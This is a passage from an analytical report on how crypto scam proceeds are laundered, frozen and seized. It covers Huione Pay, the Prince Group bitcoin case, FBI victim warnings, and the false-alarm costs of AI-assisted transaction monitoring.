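Most scam payments arrive in stablecoins, so in principle an issuer could freeze the money soon after the victim sends it. The scammers avoid that by swapping it for ether or DAI. Ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has no issuer. DAI is worth a dollar, like USDT, but a program issues it and no company can freeze it. TRM says the scammers return briefly to USDT or USDC near the end of the laundering, probably because brokers prefer them. The issuer then has another chance to freeze the money.

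Moving money faster also leaves less of it to freeze. A gang that takes in $1 million a day and holds it for 30 days has $30 million that could be frozen at any time. If it holds the money for two days, only $2 million could be frozen. In TRM's data, the average value held in scam-linked wallets fell sharply across 2024 and 2025, which fits this pattern.

Launderers also try to make the trail harder to follow. According to the Justice Department's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, associates of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, used "spraying" and "funneling", repeatedly splitting large sums across scores of addresses and then recombining the money in a few. Every step is still on the public record, but an analyst has to follow every branch.

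In the last stage, which depends most on people, money mules, casinos in Asia and brokers who trade directly with customers turn the cryptocurrency into money that a gang can spend. A few businesses can handle a large amount of this trade. TRM Labs found that an escrow service linked to Prince Group sent almost 80 percent of its funds to wallets linked to Huione Pay, the payments arm of Huione Group. Huione Pay received about $4.7 billion in July 2025 alone.

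By early December 2025, Huione Pay had halted withdrawals after an apparent bank run, and it took in only about $100 million that month. The US had cut its parent company off from American banks in October, but TRM says it is unclear whether official action caused the run. The collapse shows that a large laundering business can fail quickly when customers lose confidence in it. The total amount laundered may not have fallen, since customers could move to other services, as they did when Huione's marketplace closed.

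### Whether AI speeds up laundering

TRM's two publications seem inconsistent about AI's role in laundering. The February article lists laundering among the steps that AI accelerates, but as of August, TRM Labs had seen no AI in the on-chain laundering of ransomware payments. Instant swaps, bridges and mixers already automate that process. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, and a mixer pools many people's coins to hide who owns which.

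The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the February article is mostly describing ordinary automation. Its specific examples are scripts and routing tools, and TRM Labs concedes in the article that not all laundering relies on advanced machine learning. Without a language model, a short script could split every incoming payment into ten parts, swap them for ether and forward them to a list of addresses in seconds.

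The ransomware finding probably applies to scams too, because both kinds of criminal can use the same swap services and bridges. Scam networks have to track many more payments, often smaller ones, but ordinary software does this well. The 48-hour pattern is not evidence of AI either, because TRM attributes it to pressure from law enforcement, and a person could move the money that fast by hand.

Still, TRM's failure to observe AI is weak evidence that nobody uses it. A blockchain records a transfer but not who or what decided to make it, so an AI agent's payments could look just like a script's. Analysts would be more likely to learn about such an agent from a seized computer or an informant.

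TRM says the real bottleneck is cashing out, because criminals have to pass identity checks or find mules. A gang that could split its money across a thousand addresses in a second would gain little if it had only three accounts to withdraw it through. AI has a clearer use in cashing out, where it can fake documents and faces.

Automation can help investigators, because software tends to repeat the same steps. From August 2025, the ransomware group Akira sent each payment through a new address, then through two collection addresses, and finally to the same exchange. An analyst who has traced one payment has a good idea where the next will go. AI could cause investigators more trouble by varying the route than by moving the money faster.

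### How a freeze works

USDT exists as entries in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that records how much each address holds. Tether can add an address to a blocklist, and the program then rejects any payment from it. The scammers still have the key and can see their balance, but they can't spend it. An exchange holds its customers' coins itself, so it can freeze money more simply by refusing a withdrawal.

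Police or prosecutors can ask for a freeze, and a court can order one. Issuers and exchanges can also freeze funds on their own if they suspect a crime. None of them can block an address that holds bitcoin or ether outside an exchange. The authorities need the private key to take those coins.

Freezing the money doesn't return it to the victim. In the US, prosecutors often use civil forfeiture, a lawsuit over the property itself. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, they don't need a conviction; they only have to show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime. This lets them pursue the assets of someone who has fled or lives abroad. Victims have to file their own claims in the case.

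By the time a victim complains, the scammers have usually moved the money. The complaint can still be useful because it may identify an address that other victims are paying. Analysts can also follow the money from that address in case it reaches an exchange or is converted back into a stablecoin.

TRM runs the Beacon Network to shorten the delay. Police flag an address, and software follows the money sent from it. If any reaches a member exchange, the exchange gets an alert before the customer can withdraw it. Otherwise, an officer would have to trace the payment and find the right person at the exchange, and the money might be gone by then. TRM gives no total for the money Beacon has stopped.

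TRM Labs says the T3 Financial Crime Unit, which it runs with Tether and the TRON blockchain, has frozen over $300 million in more than 23 countries since its launch in 2024. That total covers criminal assets of all kinds. Even if all of it came from fraud, it would be less than 1 percent of the $35 billion that TRM estimates went to fraud schemes in 2025 alone.

All three T3 partners benefit from reporting a large total, so a government figure is a useful comparison. Matthew Galeotti, as head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, announced a single forfeiture complaint against more than $225 million in cryptocurrency, tied to over 400 suspected victims of investment fraud. This makes T3's total plausible, because one large case could account for most of it. The two amounts may overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

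Stolen crypto can be much easier to recover when the victim notices the theft at once. North Korean hackers stole from the exchange Binance in October 2026. By 23 November, prosecutors had moved to forfeit over $1.1 billion, part of an effort to recover more than $6 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). An exchange can see that its coins are missing and knows which addresses they left from, whereas a romance scam victim may spend weeks believing that the investment is doing well.

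Criminals can also avoid businesses that cooperate with the police. TRM Labs found that flows between sanctioned entities and centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30 percent from 2024 to 2025, while these entities' flows with decentralised services and services that don't check identities rose by over 200 percent. Most of these entities are not scammers, but scammers can use the same services. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, has warned that gaps in one country's rules can have consequences worldwide (cited in Transparency International U.S., 2026).

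### The Prince Group bitcoin

The US made the largest seizure connected to scam compounds without a freeze. In October 2025, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Prince Group's chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The same day, the US and Britain announced sanctions, and the US asked a court to let it keep 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, that were already in its custody.

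The Justice Department alleges that Chen put stolen money into bitcoin mining, in which computers earn new coins by processing transactions. Mining suits a launderer because a new coin has no earlier owner, so its transaction history doesn't lead back to a victim's payment. The stolen money is connected to the coin only through purchases of equipment and electricity, which may not appear on a blockchain. Prosecutors say Chen boasted that the profit was considerable "because there is no cost". Chen denies the charges.

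The public still doesn't know how the US got the coins. According to Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026), they disappeared from the mining business LuBian in December 2020, in what looked like a hack, and sat untouched until someone moved them to new wallets in mid-2024. A Chinese state agency has accused the US of leading the hack. American prosecutors have declined to explain how the US got the coins, and one former prosecutor told Bloomberg that disclosing such methods could harm future investigations.

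The dates are also a problem for the government's case. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found that some of the frauds described most specifically in the forfeiture complaint took place in 2021 and 2022. Money stolen then can't have paid for coins that had stopped moving in 2020. The government can still win by connecting the coins to earlier frauds, but it needs evidence of those frauds.

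ICIJ also found errors in the indictment's use of photographs. Prosecutors presented one picture as an example of Prince Group's violence, but it had appeared on a Mongolian-language website in 2020 with a story about an unusual medical accident. A man in another picture told ICIJ he had been hurt in a drunken fight in 2015. These errors give the defence a reason to question the rest of the evidence, though they don't clear Chen.

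Victims have had little success so far. The Justice Department quickly rejected claims from lawyers representing hundreds of people, partly because the claimants had not shown that their money was connected to these particular coins. One lawyer, Daniel Thornburgh, spent a week in Cambodia interviewing former compound workers but could not find the necessary documents. The better the laundering worked, the harder it is for victims to prove a claim. Some advocates want a special fund that would not require each victim to trace a payment.

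By March 2026, the coins' value had fallen to about $9 billion, and Chen's lawyers had asked the judge to dismiss the forfeiture case. In late June, the government asked the judge to order Chen and Prince Group to answer written questions, as MLex's *US asks judge to order Prince Group, founder to respond* (2026) reports.

Chen is unlikely to appear in court in Brooklyn soon because Cambodia extradited him to China in January. Zhang (2026), in *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*, cites a report in the Chinese magazine Caixin that Chen was formally arrested on 6 July. Chinese prosecutors dropped a charge of concealing criminal proceeds and added others, including intentional injury, which can carry the death penalty.

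The seizure doesn't show how profitable AI-enabled scams are, since the coins left LuBian almost two years before ChatGPT was released. It also makes up most of any seizure total that includes it. In November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) quoted FBI Director Kash Patel as saying that Operation Blackout, the bureau's campaign against scam centres, had seized nearly $17 billion. That figure probably includes the Prince Group bitcoin at its original value, in which case all the other seizures came to about $2 billion.

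### Warning victims during a scam

Through Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, the FBI identifies victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and tries to reach them while they are still paying the scammer. One way to find these victims is to trace the payments received by a known scam address back to an exchange, which can supply the customers' names. This can work even if the victims haven't complained and don't suspect fraud.

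By early 2025, the FBI had told more than 4,300 people that they were being scammed, and 76 percent of them had not known, according to *FBI takes action to thwart crypto scams* (Lehigh Valley Press, 2025). Sasha Jones of NBC6 Miami reported that the FBI estimated these warnings had saved them more than $285 million. That is about 5 percent of the $5.8 billion that victims of crypto investment fraud reported losing in 2024.

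In August 2026, TRM Labs gave a lower figure of $225.8 million, without giving dates. A running total should not fall, so this figure may cover a single year. It is unrelated to the $225 million forfeiture that Galeotti announced. The most recent official figures cover Operation Blackout as a whole. Patel said the FBI had directly warned over 11,000 Americans and prevented more than $690 million in potential losses.

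These savings are harder to verify than a seizure, because the FBI has to estimate what people would have paid if nobody had called them. The early figures come to about $66,000 for each person notified, or $87,000 counting only those who did not already know they were being scammed. People who reported crypto investment fraud in 2025 had lost about $117,000 on average. For the estimate to be right, a typical unaware victim would have had to lose another three-quarters of that amount. This is possible, since scammers push for larger deposits towards the end, but some victims would have run out of money or become suspicious.

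The FBI could test the estimate with its own records. Agents can't call everyone on the same day, so some victims wait longer than others. If the order of the calls were close to random, the payments victims made while waiting would show what a warning prevents.

Even so, this approach seems promising, because three in four of those notified needed the information. It also works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the scammer's messages. The main weakness is that an unexpected call from someone claiming to be an FBI agent sounds like an impersonation scam. A sensible victim would hang up and call the bureau's public number, and the agents have to allow for that.

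### Stopping the payment or the approach

Banks and exchanges can warn a customer before any money leaves, but each sees only part of the scam. To a bank, a transfer to a well-known exchange looks like an ordinary purchase. The exchange can see the destination address and check it against known scam addresses, but it may not know that the customer has just emptied a retirement account. They could give better warnings if they shared what they knew, but they would also be sharing information about many customers who had done nothing unusual.

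Coinbase's success against the fake Tesla giveaway is the best evidence for such warnings, but a giveaway is a fairly easy case because many people suddenly pay the same new address. A pig-butchering victim may be the only person paying a particular address. They may also have spent weeks learning to trust the person who supplied it, so a pop-up warning may not be enough to stop them.

Police and platforms can also try to remove scams before anyone sees them. TRM Labs writes that platforms are removing scam advertising "at scale", but gives no numbers. A count of removed advertisements would be of little use, since a gang can post the same one again from another account. The number of people who saw each advertisement before it was removed would be more useful.

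A Brooklyn case shows why prevention matters more than recovery for many victims. In October 2026, the district attorney announced that investigators had disabled 241 fraudulent domains used against Russian-speaking Americans, according to Faridi's *Brooklyn DA And FBI Disrupt Multinational Crypto Scam Targeting Russian-Speaking Americans* (2026). *Brooklyn Prosecutors and FBI Disrupt 241 Crypto Scam Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the three-year inquiry found losses in the tens of millions of dollars, but prosecutors recovered only about $300,000. Even if the losses were only $20 million, that is 1.5 percent of the money.

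Another idea is to waste scammers' time with AI "victims", programs that pretend to be interested and keep the conversation going. If three of a worker's 30 conversations are with these programs, the worker loses a tenth of the day. But this works only while the scammers' time is scarce. When a language model writes their messages too, a fake victim costs them a few cents, unless it reaches the specialists who ask for money.

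The programs may be more useful for gathering evidence. A fake victim who agrees to invest will receive a payment address, and an exchange could block payments to that address before a real victim pays. Scammers could respond by giving each person a different address, but they would still have to bring the money together somewhere.

### Defensive AI and false alarms

TRM Labs argues that defenders need AI to keep up. In February, it described an "unbalanced playing field" in which attackers can tolerate thousands of failures while investigators have to justify every action. In August, it wrote that AI had scaled the response to crime "in roughly equal measure" and described a "current parity between offense and defense". TRM gives no measurements for either view.

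The argument for using AI to trace money is reasonable, because following a payment through hundreds of addresses is repetitive work that can be checked against a clear record. TRM Labs says AI has cut some of this work from days to minutes. If gangs move their money within 48 hours, saving two days could determine whether any is left to freeze. But TRM does not report how often its software links an address to the wrong person.

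Even a small error rate matters because nearly all payments are legitimate. Suppose an exchange handles a million payments a week, 1,000 of them to scammers, and its software catches 90 percent of those 1,000.

| Invented figures, per week | 1 percent of honest payments flagged | 0.1 percent of honest payments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Honest payments flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
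| Alerts that concern a real scam | 8 percent | 47 percent |

With the less accurate software, 11 out of 12 alerts are false. That may be acceptable if an alert only opens a short chat. If each chat takes five minutes, honest customers would lose about 830 hours a week in total. At Chainalysis's average of $2,764 per scam payment, the 900 real alerts would cover about $2.5 million in payments, so the warnings would be worthwhile even if many victims ignored them.

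The same software would be far too inaccurate to decide which accounts to freeze. Almost 10,000 honest customers a week would lose access to their money, and some would miss rent or wages. Someone who sold a laptop for USDT might also find the payment frozen because the buyer's coins came from a scam. An exchange can use a sensitive system for warnings but needs much stronger evidence before it blocks an account.

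TRM says a human still makes the final decision, which is a sensible safeguard but limits what AI can speed up. Reviewing all 10,890 alerts at five minutes each would take about 23 full-time employees. Doubling the number of alerts would double the number of reviewers needed, unless the software also became more accurate. The exchange would gain more from cutting false alarms by 90 percent, because about four people could then do the reviews and still catch just as many scams.
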